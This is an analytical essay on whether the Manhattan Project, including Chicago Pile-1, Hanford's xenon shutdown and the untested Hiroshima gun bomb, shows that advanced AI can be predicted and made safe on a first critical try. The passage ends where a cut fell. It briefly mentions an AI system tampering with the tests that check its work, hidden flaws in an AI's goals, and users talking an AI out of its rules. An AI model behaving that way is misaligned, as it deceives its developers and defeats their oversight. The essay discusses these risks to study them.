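# The atomic bomb as a precedent for predicting advanced AI: the arguments on both sides

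## The claim that the bomb worked first time

The United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme that employed more than 100,000 people. The project produced two designs, and both worked the first time they were detonated. Its scientists tested the plutonium design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a trial code-named Trinity, and an American aircraft dropped another bomb of that design on Nagasaki on 9 August. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue about this record because some of them expect the developers of a sufficiently powerful AI system to get only one chance too.

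In 2023 a Twitter user called EigenGender described it as "pretty noteworthy" that the makers of the first nuclear weapons "couldn't do any experiments", relied on a lot of mathematics and still succeeded on the first try. EigenGender drew no lesson for AI in those words, but Eliezer Yudkowsky did in his reply. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He agreed and attributed the success to the weapon makers' "analytic precise prediction of desired outcomes and of each intervening step". He wrote that the makers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) had nothing close to that mastery and faced a much harder problem.

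Users of other forums reposted the exchange to mock it. One asked why the government had built Oak Ridge, the project's enormous plant town in Tennessee, if nobody needed experiments. This objection is weak because Oak Ridge mainly manufactured uranium-235. Another pointed out that the physicists had run a betting pool on the size of the Trinity explosion, which suggests that they had not predicted it precisely. The phrase "any experiments" is false if taken literally, because the project's laboratories constantly tested the parts of the bombs. It is closer to the truth if it means explosions of a complete bomb.

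Yudkowsky credited the bomb's designers with what may be called predictive mastery, the ability to use a tested theory to say in advance what a device will do at each step and why. Judging whether they had it requires knowing roughly what they had to predict.

### How a fission bomb works

In fission, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility within about a week, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

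Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A splitting nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some escape through the surface of the metal, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting, so k is 2.5 times the share of neutrons that cause another fission. If that share is 40 per cent, k equals 1 and the reaction just sustains itself, a state physicists call criticality. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows quickly if k is above 1. If k is 2, the eightieth generation contains 2⁸⁰ fissions, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

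A larger lump of metal has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1. It varies with the purity, shape and density of the material, and with any surrounding shell that reflects neutrons. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another. Each piece was below the critical mass, but together they were well above it. The plutonium bomb used explosives to squeeze a core until its density took k past 1.

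A nuclear explosion's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The yield was about 13 kilotons (13,000 tons) at Hiroshima and 21 kilotons at Nagasaki. Yield is harder to calculate than critical mass because it depends on how much fission happens before the core flies apart. The reaction heats the core and makes it expand, so neutrons escape more easily and k drops back below 1 while most of the uranium still has not fissioned.

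Fusion is the opposite process, in which light nuclei such as those of hydrogen join and release energy. It needs extreme temperatures, which hydrogen bombs produce with a fission bomb. The United States first exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

### How developers make an AI system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that trains the network, but not the rules it later uses to answer a question or plan a task. Training starts with random weights. A program gives the network some examples, compares its output with the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more examples, which for a large language model add up to trillions of words.

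Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1/2 the loss is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero.

Developers care less about loss than about capability, meaning what the system can do, such as write a working program or find a flaw in one. Alignment is different from both, and means the match between what the system pursues and what its developers intend. A system may write excellent software and still tamper with the tests that check its work when it cannot solve a problem. Physicists could reason from k towards a yield with equations they had already tried out on other things, but nobody has a comparable equation that leads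 from loss to a list of skills, let alone to alignment.

### Four readings of the record

On the most hopeful reading, the bomb shows that calculation can be enough to make a new technology work the first time. *The Manhattan Project* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor about the memoir of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, rates the bomb by far the most impressive case of a major innovation that worked on its first test. The blogger's other candidates, including the moon landing and the space shuttle, look like smaller advances on existing technology. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Barak, 2023) points out that government officials approved the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, when nobody had yet produced a chain reaction and the stock of uranium-235 and plutonium was minuscule.

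Some AI researchers want to make similar calculations. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system, which it calls the Compton constant. The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper itself calls apocryphal, he supported the Trinity test because he had seen a low enough estimate of the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. The bomb shows that something new and complicated can work first time, but it doesn't show how often such things do.

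Yudkowsky uses the same success to show what AI developers lack. Barak holds a milder version of this view. He observes that although the bomb was very hard to build, physicists could estimate its power beforehand to within an order of magnitude, and could roughly predict plutonium's potential for fission before anyone had made any. In 2023 he judged that AI forecasters could predict near-term results on particular benchmarks fairly well, but could predict longer-term progress and real-world effects only poorly. A reader commented on his post that a fairer comparison might be a world that discovered fission before Newton or Galileo. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) had already called basic research on AGI much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project. According to the paper, the scientific route to the bomb was clear enough by 1942 for a massively funded engineering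 project to complete the work.

Yudkowsky's worry about missing theory concerns what he calls, in *AGI Ruin*, the first critical try: the first use of a system powerful enough that nobody could undo a failure. He does not claim there that alignment is impossible for human science, if it had a hundred years. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties one version of the idea to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and asks whether there has to be such a point. The bomb was hardly a critical try in this sense. Had the device at Trinity been a dud, its makers would have lost some plutonium and some time, and they would have built another. (The fear about the atmosphere is the exception.)

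Yudkowsky has since tied first-time success less closely to good theory. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) discusses the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was to enter orbit. Its engineers knew the relevant physics as exactly as they needed to. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. He argues that such knowledge brought the mission close to success but did not guarantee it, and that AI developers are in a far worse position, like medieval alchemists who had recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would. He also denies ever having asked anyone to get AI right by pure theory. A commenter on the essay summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that good theory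 would help a lot on the first critical try, though it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and that iteration without theory would help much less.

That is more defensible than the 2023 tweet, and it also weakens the tweet. If people with excellent theory can lose a spacecraft on the first attempt, theory alone does not explain why two bomb designs worked. Something else must have helped, such as the simplicity of the gun design, which Ord calls easy compared with the rest of the programme.

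The critics who brought up the betting pool could have made the serious argument that the designers knew less than the legend suggests. According to the Bayesian Investor post, the project's estimate in October 1942 of the material needed for each bomb was accurate only to within a factor of ten. A couple of months later, Groves asked whether the leading plan for making plutonium would work. One expert was 99 per cent confident that it would, and another gave it a 1 per cent chance. There were also errors of principle. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, so a bomb that ran on slow neutrons was a natural idea. It would have fizzled, because the heat would have pushed the atoms apart before the reaction got far. Ord reports that the American programme missed both this problem and its solution for two years, until the British pointed them out.

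An accurate estimate does not always reflect good understanding, either. Compton's early formula for the efficiency of a bomb gave a result comparable to that of the Hiroshima weapon, but *Equivalence of the Compton and Bethe-Feynman Yield Formulas* (2026) suggests that this may have been a coincidence. The formula holds constant a ratio that would probably vary in a real weapon, although the paper finds the approximation reasonable for a simplified bare core. Later designers also found it hard to be confident. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons teams who, no longer allowed to run nuclear tests, feared that even a new epoxy might stop an old bomb from working.

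Barak also notes that when the project's leaders had to choose between three approaches, they pursued all three, so that the project could succeed even if two failed. They therefore needed to be right about very little in advance. However, most of the embarrassing estimates date from 1942 or before, and the physicists spent the next three years taking measurements. By July 1945 they may well have had a mastery that they lacked when they began. In that case, Yudkowsky is right about the mastery, but the premise that they succeeded without experiments is false.

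The remaining view is that the bomb is weak evidence about AI either way. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI and nuclear technology resemble each other in their consequences rather than their physics, and describes modern AI systems as often opaque even to those who study them. Ord thinks the history is well worth studying, but he warns of major disanalogies and compares the history to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land. Much of the research that uses the early nuclear years as an analogy concerns other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers draw on the period for lessons about secrecy and about the brief periods when radical proposals for control become politically possible.

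*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, objects to arguments from famous wrong forecasts, such as Fermi's doubts about nuclear energy, because these are not an unbiased sample of the forecaster's predictions. The objection applies equally to famous successes. People discuss the bomb because it worked spectacularly, and they seldom cite projects that failed on the first attempt as lessons about calculation.

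### Five things one might predict

The participants in this argument often have different predictions in mind, and the bomb's makers were not equally good at all of them. There are at least five:

1. Whether a technology is possible at all.
2. When it will arrive, which depends heavily on what it costs.
3. How well it will perform: the yield of a bomb, or the capabilities of an AI model.
4. What side effects it will have, physical or political.
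5. How it will behave in use, outside the laboratory and among people who have plans of their own. Alignment belongs mostly here.

Early calculations of whether a bomb was possible got the critical mass badly wrong. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass of uranium at 44 tons, or 13 with a neutron reflector, both too heavy for any aircraft to carry. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and arrived at "a pound or two". Their figure was too low by a factor of more than ten, but they were right that a bomb was practical, and their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee to investigate.

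Ord has compared the accuracy of different kinds of prediction in the committee's report of July 1941, four years before Hiroshima. The cost estimates were the least accurate. The committee estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that, and its estimate of the operating cost per bomb was about seventy times too low. Its predictions of performance were much better. It expected 10 kilograms of uranium-235 to yield 3.6 kilotons, or 0.36 kilotons per kilogram. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, 80 per cent of it uranium-235, and yielded about 13 kilotons, or about 0.25 kilotons per kilogram of uranium-235.

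The project's timing looks remarkable by comparison, because the uranium and plutonium branches had little in common but delivered their bombs within three days of each other. Ord attributes this partly to coincidence and partly to accurate timetabling. But the managers could also put more money into whichever branch was falling behind, and meeting a date that way takes less foresight than predicting it without intervening.

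Physics was less useful for predicting the political side effects. Stalin knew about the American project from his spies and had authorised a Soviet one in 1942, but Barak notes that the destruction of Hiroshima made him increase its resources massively. What would happen when the bombs were used was even harder to predict. The Nagasaki bomb had a larger yield than the Hiroshima bomb but killed about 60 per cent as many people, because the location was less suited to it. Its crew had orders to drop it only if they could see the target. Short of fuel, they decided to disobey and aim by radar, but by luck they were then able to aim by sight.

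## The first reactor and the surprise at Hanford

The first reactor is the best evidence that the bomb's makers could accurately predict how their technology would behave. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football ground, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a heap of graphite bricks and uranium. Fermi correctly predicted which movement of a control rod would start the reaction. Less than two years later, the first full-size reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, stopped running within about a day of starting up, for a reason nobody had predicted.

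### How Fermi's team knew when to stop building

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, so it can sustain a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons, which then split uranium-235 far more readily. Graphite slowed the neutrons in the Chicago pile. The value of k depended on the material, since impurities absorb neutrons, and on the size of the pile. The physicists could calculate how many neutrons would leak out of a pile of a given size. They had to measure the effect of the material, which they expressed as the k of an imaginary pile so large that no neutrons could leak out.

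They measured it on piles far too small to become critical. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report with appendices by his colleagues, gives the method. The team stacked a column of graphite and uranium about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high and put a neutron source near the bottom. Higher up the neutrons thinned out, by roughly the same fraction with each step. In better material new fissions replaced more of the lost neutrons, so the numbers fell more slowly. Let b be the height over which they fall by a factor of e (about 2.72), a the effective width of the column, and L a measure of how far a neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it. Then

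k − 1 = L² (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

In one of these piles a was 257 cm, b was 64.5 cm and L² was 666 cm², which gives a k of 1.039. For a sphere of such material the critical radius is πL/√(k − 1), or about 4 metres. A k of 1.01 would have doubled the radius to about 8 metres, so small differences in k mattered a great deal.

The first pile of this kind that Fermi measured, at Columbia University in 1941, gave a k of 0.87, which meant that no quantity of the material could have sustained a chain reaction. Purer graphite and uranium raised the figure above 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, gives 1.07 for the arrangement with uranium metal and 1.03 and 1.04 for the two with uranium oxide. The project's scientists built thirty small piles before the large one, according to *The First Pile* (1946), a history by Allardice and Trapnell based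 largely on participants' recollections.

Working backwards from the finished pile, Fermi found that these measurements had understated k by 0.003 or 0.004. His figures imply an expected critical radius of about 3.67 metres and an actual one of 3.55, an error of 3 per cent. The original design overestimated the size needed by much more, partly on purpose. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team had ordered a square balloon to enclose the pile, in case they needed to pump out the air to save neutrons.

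They took readings as they built, so they did not have to rely on the design estimate. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. If k for an infinitely large pile of the material were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would stay constant. If that k is above 1, A grows faster and rises without limit as the pile approaches criticality, so R²/A falls to zero.

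| Layers built | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The last column reaches zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57. A straight line through the readings at layers 29 and 36 would have put the critical point near layer 49, so the early estimate was too low, which was the safe direction, and later readings corrected it. Allardice and Trapnell write that Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick", but they add that he did so from measurements of the partly finished pile. This short extrapolation, along a curve whose end he understood from theory, is still impressive, but it differs from designing the pile correctly on paper.

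### What happened on 2 December

Once the last layer was on, only strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile below criticality. In the Department of Energy's account, *CP-1 Goes Critical*, George Weil pulled out the final rod in stages while Fermi watched the instruments and worked his slide rule. While the pile was subcritical, each withdrawal made the neutron count rise and then level off. In the afternoon Fermi told Arthur Compton that the next withdrawal would make the reaction self-sustaining, and this time the count kept climbing. John Wheeler, who had worked with Niels Bohr on the theory of fission, was in Delaware that day. In *John Wheeler's Interview* (1965), available online from the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, he recalls that he wasn't particularly excited, because the result seemed a straightforward extrapolation from what the team had already done.

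With all the cadmium out, k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings amount to a 16,384-fold increase, which they round to 16,000.

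The arithmetic is right but the inputs are doubtful. Fermi reports that with the cadmium fully out, the intensity doubled about every minute. He also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, a term that normally means the time to grow by a factor of e. Smyth explains it as the doubling time, which may be the origin of the two-minute figure. The 28 minutes are also uncertain. According to Atomic Archive, a website on nuclear history, the accepted official start time is now 3.36 p.m., not 3.25, which would leave 17 minutes before the shutdown at 3.53.

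The pile's final power is the best check on the figure of 16,000-fold growth. The pile reached about half a watt, which by Fermi's conversion formula corresponds to a foil activity of roughly 2.2 million, only about 175 times the reading at layer 54. A 16,000-fold increase ending at half a watt would have had to start from a level that the pile had already passed at layer 25. The true increase was probably a few hundred-fold or less. The argument that Yudkowsky and Soares build on the story does not depend on the larger number, since Fermi predicted exponential growth and it occurred.

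### Why the growth took minutes

A k of 1.0006 means each generation of fissions is 0.06 per cent larger than the last, so the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double (ln 2 divided by 0.0006). In a graphite pile, a neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause the next fission. If every neutron had taken that long, the power would have doubled in a little over a second.

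About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, after an average delay of around 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations from 0.001 seconds to about 0.085 (0.0065 × 13, plus 0.001). The doubling time becomes 1,155 × 0.085, or 98 seconds. This rough calculation is close to what Fermi reported, and it explains why a man with a wooden rod could control the pile by hand.

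The margin disappears when k passes about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, can sustain the growth by themselves, a condition physicists call prompt criticality. At a k of 1.02, if nothing intervened, the power would double about every twentieth of a second and rise more than 500,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator to react.

Wheeler remembers that in 1939 experiments, rather than theory, revealed the delayed neutrons that provide this margin, and that physicists "really had no right to expect such an effect". By 1942 Fermi's team knew about them and could plan around them, but it was lucky that reactors are controllable at all.

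Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor which goes 0.65 per cent too far "explodes", and describe a very narrow margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. This could mislead readers into picturing a bomb. In a bomb each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, roughly 100,000 times shorter than in the pile. A runaway pile would melt, burn or burst after a tiny fraction of its uranium had fissioned, and k would then fall. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, the physicists designed the pile to react slowly and the bomb to react as fast as possible. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the accident more accurately, as a graphite fire or a mass of molten uranium that would have contaminated part of Chicago.

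### Was it understanding that kept the pile safe?

Their argument starts from how careless the experiment looks. The pile had no shielding, cooling or containment building, and it stood in the middle of a large city. Young men who had dropped out of high school stacked the bricks. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, a senior government science administrator, is said to have turned white when he heard.

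They argue that the pile did not melt down because Fermi understood the physics in advance. He knew that the reaction was exponential, that it would behave very differently above a k of 1 than below it, and that prompt criticality lay just beyond. So he stopped at 1.0006. Someone who had only noticed that bigger heaps of these bricks gave off more heat might have built one ten times as large to see what happened. Inspectors and a safety handbook would not have helped them much, because nobody would have known what to put in the handbook.

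They then imagine a dispute in a world without Fermi. One character sees no reason to stop as long as scientists disagree about where the danger begins. The other replies that the disagreement should worry him more, since it shows that nobody understands the bricks. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in this position. They write that people cannot model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction, and that at some unknown point this will lead to something far worse than a radioactive Chicago.

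They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. Later nuclear engineers met unpleasant surprises, such as the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which had about three times the expected yield. If some unknown effect had pushed k up to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, they write, there would now be an exclusion zone in Chicago. They do not conclude that he should have cancelled the experiment, because the United States was at war with Germany, which might have been building its own bomb, and the worst outcome would not have ended the human species.

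The other accounts describe more safeguards. A motor would automatically drive one rod into the pile if the reaction grew too strong, and weights would pull in the safety rods. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held back another rod. Three men waited on a platform, ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution, and each group rehearsed its part. Fermi found that any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The automatic rod went in that morning because someone had set its threshold too low, and the group then broke for lunch. According to Fermi, an automatic device also ended the first run, but according to the Department of Energy, he gave the order to end it.

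These precautions suggest that Fermi was not relying on his equations alone, but they do little to weaken the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the pile lacked the ostentatious safety measures that bureaucrats demand, and an axe and some buckets do not fit that description. The precautions also depended on knowing the physics. Someone who did not know that cadmium absorbs neutrons would have had no reason to stand over the pile with a cadmium solution, and without delayed neutrons there would have been little time to pour it. Compton let the experiment go ahead because Fermi persuaded him that the calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by the Department of Energy, still called the experiment a gamble.

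However, Fermi had succeeded only at low power. He ran the pile at half a watt, and ten days later at about 200 watts, so he avoided effects that appear only in powerful reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point themselves. The reactor at Hanford was a much harder test of the same understanding. Its designers planned for 250 megawatts, 500 million times the power of the first run in Chicago.

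### The reactor that stopped

DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the Hanford plant to make plutonium for the bomb. The plant's B Reactor first went critical on 26 September 1944. It ran normally for a while, but then its power fell, even though the operators kept withdrawing the control rods, until it shut down. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Marshall recalled, as quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Some hours later the reactor restarted by itself.

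The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when iodine-135, a fission product, decays. Both have half-lives of several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons so strongly that a small amount can bring k below 1. Because most of it forms through the iodine, it took hours to build up after the reactor started, and after the shutdown it slowly decayed until the reaction could begin again. The Chicago pile had run at such low power that it produced far too little xenon to notice.

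Physicists had worried about this kind of problem but had not foreseen its size. *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986), also from the Nuclear Museum, gives the figures. Babcock, a DuPont chemist, worked closely with Wheeler on the reactor's design. The barn is the unit for how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and the largest value then known was about 50,000 barns. Wheeler calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only if its value exceeded about 150,000. Babcock puts xenon-135 at about 3.5 million, 70 times the previous record.

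Babcock and Wheeler might have caught the problem earlier. They went to Oak Ridge, where a smaller reactor was already running, to look for signs of a poison when it started and stopped. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to detect any. Babcock believed he had the authority to insist on proper measurements, but he had to keep working with the operators and didn't want to make enemies. More than forty years later, he still did not know whether he had been right not to insist.

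At Hanford, theory was useful after the reactor failed. People on the site suggested that water was leaking into the graphite, that boron from the river was coating the tubes, or that nitrogen from the air was building up. Wheeler reasoned from how long the reactor took to lose power and recover that the substance poisoning it must be radioactive and come from the decay of another radioactive substance. A chart of known fission products left a few candidates. His group calculated how each would behave, and the results for iodine and xenon matched the record of the control rods. Fermi checked the calculation and worked out how much of the poison there was. The physicists had the answer about a day after the trouble began.

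The remedy was more uranium, and the reactor had room for it. The original design had 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont had built 2,004. (Some accounts give the spare capacity as a third and others as a quarter, because 504 is about a third of 1,500 and about a quarter of 2,004.) The operators filled the extra channels, and by Christmas the reactor had delivered its first irradiated uranium. Babcock thought that without the extra channels the reactor would at first have made no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day, instead of the planned 250. Wheeler thought the project would have needed months to build another reactor, which would have been too late for the war.

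### Theory or margin

The usual moral is that cautious engineers saved overconfident theorists. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, a government history, says that DuPont installed the extra tubes over the objections of scientists who complained that the company was too cautious. A letter in Physics Today, *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, credits the DuPont engineer Hood Worthington with the margin, which was normal practice in chemical plants. A DuPont engineer wrote a comic verse in which George Graves, the assistant technical director, demands "stuff to spare" in case the "longhairs" (the physicists) have missed something.

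The people involved give a more mixed account. Wheeler gives most of the credit to Graves. Graves told S. L. Sanger in an interview that the change came from "the Chicago people", the physicists, and that DuPont had to accept it because otherwise there was every reason to think the plant would not work. Babcock says he argued for it with Wheeler urging him on. They told the manufacturing department mainly that the aluminium tubes had turned out slightly too thick and that other engineers kept adding instruments and safety rods, all of which absorbed neutrons. They hardly relied on exotic fission products. Babcock compared spare reactivity (the excess of k over 1) to money in the bank, which one could spend on anything. The change delayed the shield blocks by about a week, because their holes had to match the channels.

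The margin saved the reactor, and it would have done so even if nobody had thought of xenon. But the designers knew from theory which quantity needed a margin. Every unwanted absorber, known or unknown, lowers k, so a single reserve could cover both thick tubes and xenon's record-breaking absorption. An engineer who did not know about k could have strengthened the building or installed bigger pumps, but neither would have helped.

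If Chicago and Hanford succeeded mainly because of theory, the lesson for AI is that developers should not go much further until they understand their systems far better, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. If they succeeded mainly because of wide safety margins, the outlook is more hopeful, since developers could stay well inside the limits of what they can control without first having a complete science of neural networks. Hanford gives some support to this second view, because physicists with an excellent theory were badly wrong about an important number and the project still met its deadline.

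It is hard to say, though, what an AI developer should hold in reserve. Engineers can measure k in a reactor, but no single measurable quantity reflects both a hidden flaw in an AI system's goals and a weakness that lets users talk it out of its rules. Research into the inner workings of AI models may eventually provide a closer equivalent.

It also mattered that xenon stopped the reactor, because this gave everyone time to think. A failure on the first critical try would be very different, since by definition nobody could undo it. Extra fuel helps when a reaction is too weak, but it would have made one that was too strong even stronger. For that case Hanford had a separate set of safety rods (29 of them, as Babcock remembered), which dropped into the reactor in two or three seconds. An AI developer worried about losing control needs a safeguard like those rods, and the spare fuel channels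 are no evidence that one is available.

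## How the parts of the first bombs were tested

Most of the experiments on the bombs' parts took place at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that Robert Oppenheimer directed. The uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima without a full-scale test, but Carr (2021) writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, an account from the laboratory itself, that its staff "rigorously tested" every component.

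### The bomb nobody had exploded

The designers could test the gun bomb almost completely because its mechanical and nuclear behaviour hardly affected each other until the last moment. Ordinary uranium cannot explode but has practically the same mechanical properties as uranium-235. *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official record, calls it a perfect substitute for the mechanical work (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). Engineers could therefore fire ordinary uranium from the gun to see how the pieces came together, while physicists slowly assembled pieces of uranium-235 and counted neutrons.

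The engineers started with small guns, some with a bore of only 20 millimetres, because the mechanics scaled up reliably. The heat treatment of steel did not scale as well, so from December 1944 they did nearly all their firing at full size. They fired each barrel two or three times, with a 200-pound projectile leaving at about 300 metres a second. The first steel case they made to hold the target turned out to be the best. They used it four times on the range, then fitted it to the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

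Aircraft also dropped test bombs over Utah, some of them complete except for having ordinary uranium in place of uranium-235. The team dug these up to examine the pieces. Thirty-two drops succeeded, and in one the gun failed to fire because of a wiring mistake. Carr calls the odds of a malfunction in the finished weapon "astronomically small", which is hard to reconcile with that failure.

For the nuclear half of the problem, physicists put a neutron source inside larger and larger spheres of uranium-235 and counted the neutrons that came out. The results agreed closely with their calculations, so they could extrapolate to the critical mass, as Fermi had done from his unfinished pile. They also used a model of the gun to check the risk of a premature chain reaction. Shortly before the real projectile and target left for the Pacific, a group at Los Alamos brought the two together just far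 enough to reach criticality, as a last check on the predictions.

The nearest the laboratory came to the explosion itself was an experiment that the physicists called tickling the dragon's tail. They dropped a slug of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen, through a hole in an almost critical stack of the same material. While the slug was passing through, prompt neutrons alone could sustain the chain reaction, a condition that Fermi had taken care to avoid in Chicago. The power reached as much as 20 million watts and the temperature rose by up to 2°C per millisecond, until the slug fell out of the other side. This was direct evidence of an explosive chain reaction, although the hydrogen made it much slower than the reaction in a bomb.

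Hawkins and colleagues judged the untested gun bomb more certain to work than the implosion bomb, which the laboratory did test. This judgment is reasonable because only one step of the gun bomb's operation had never been observed, and the physicists knew from measurements what state the chain reaction would be in when that step began.

### Measurements that ended two designs

The calculations needed numbers that only experiments could supply. When Los Alamos opened in April 1943, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the same history, no experiment had yet fully confirmed that a bomb was possible. Physicists had not measured how many neutrons a nucleus releases when a fast neutron splits it, or established whether those neutrons emerge quickly enough for a bomb. They had not counted the neutrons from plutonium at all, although the government had already decided to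 build the Hanford reactors to make plutonium. That July, they measured an almost invisible speck of it and found that it released slightly more neutrons per fission than uranium-235, which was good news for the project.

Other measurements counted against a bomb made from uranium hydride, which the laboratory had hoped to build. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. If this effect had been strong enough to make up exactly for the lost speed, a hydride bomb would have needed much less uranium without exploding more slowly. Early data at high and low neutron energies seemed to fit this idea, but the two curves did not join up. Measurements at the energies in between showed that the effect did not make up for the lost speed where the design needed it to, and by the spring of 1944 the laboratory had given the hydride bomb a low priority.

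In May 1944 the laboratory started the Water Boiler, a small reactor that ran on enriched uranium dissolved in water. The theorists had predicted its critical mass almost exactly, but they admitted that they had made some blind assumptions and been lucky. When the laboratory later built critical assemblies of uranium hydride, the predicted size was wrong by about 50 per cent. The theorists mostly blamed the measured constants they had put into their equations, though they couldn't be sure that their methods were sound.

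The most serious failure concerned the plutonium bomb, which was originally going to use a gun as well. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction when the two pieces have only just become critical. The bomb then blows itself apart before they are fully together, releasing little energy. If neutrons able to start a lasting chain appear at an average rate of N per second, and the dangerous part of the assembly takes t seconds, the chance that none appears in that time is e^(−Nt). That is 90 per cent if Nt is 0.1, 37 per cent if it is 1, and about one in 22,000 if it is 10. Keeping the same chance with ten times as many neutrons would therefore require a projectile ten times as fast. Since a gun's weight rises with the square of the projectile's speed, the gun would be a hundred times as heavy.

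The planned plutonium gun would fire its projectile at about 900 metres a second, already near the practical limit. Its designers thought most of the stray neutrons would come from impurities. Every gram of plutonium emits two billion alpha particles a second, which can knock neutrons out of light elements, so the chemists had to keep some impurities below one part per million. Spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit, seemed a smaller problem. The physicist Emilio Segrè's group had measured it in plutonium made with a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and the rate was low enough for a gun.

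In the summer of 1944 the group tested plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge and found a significantly higher rate of spontaneous fission. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 nuclei absorb another neutron without splitting and become plutonium-240, which often fissions spontaneously. A sample that was put back into a reactor had an even higher rate. Hanford would irradiate its plutonium heavily, so the physicists could predict that the gun would be too slow. Separating out the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous plant, and there was no time to build one.

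The gun itself worked. Its designers had specified a maximum pressure of 75,000 pounds per square inch, and in tests it did not permanently deform until the pressure reached 90,000. Segrè's earlier measurements were also correct, but he had made them on material that differed from what the bomb would contain.

The physicists were partly prepared for this problem. Measurements for the hydride bomb, which would not have worked, had led them to suspect that plutonium would capture neutrons in this way. They had also built more sensitive neutron counters after a report from France claimed that polonium emitted neutrons spontaneously, though they did not believe the claim and it was probably false. The laboratory discovered the problem a year before Trinity, when it could still change the design.

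### The experiments on implosion

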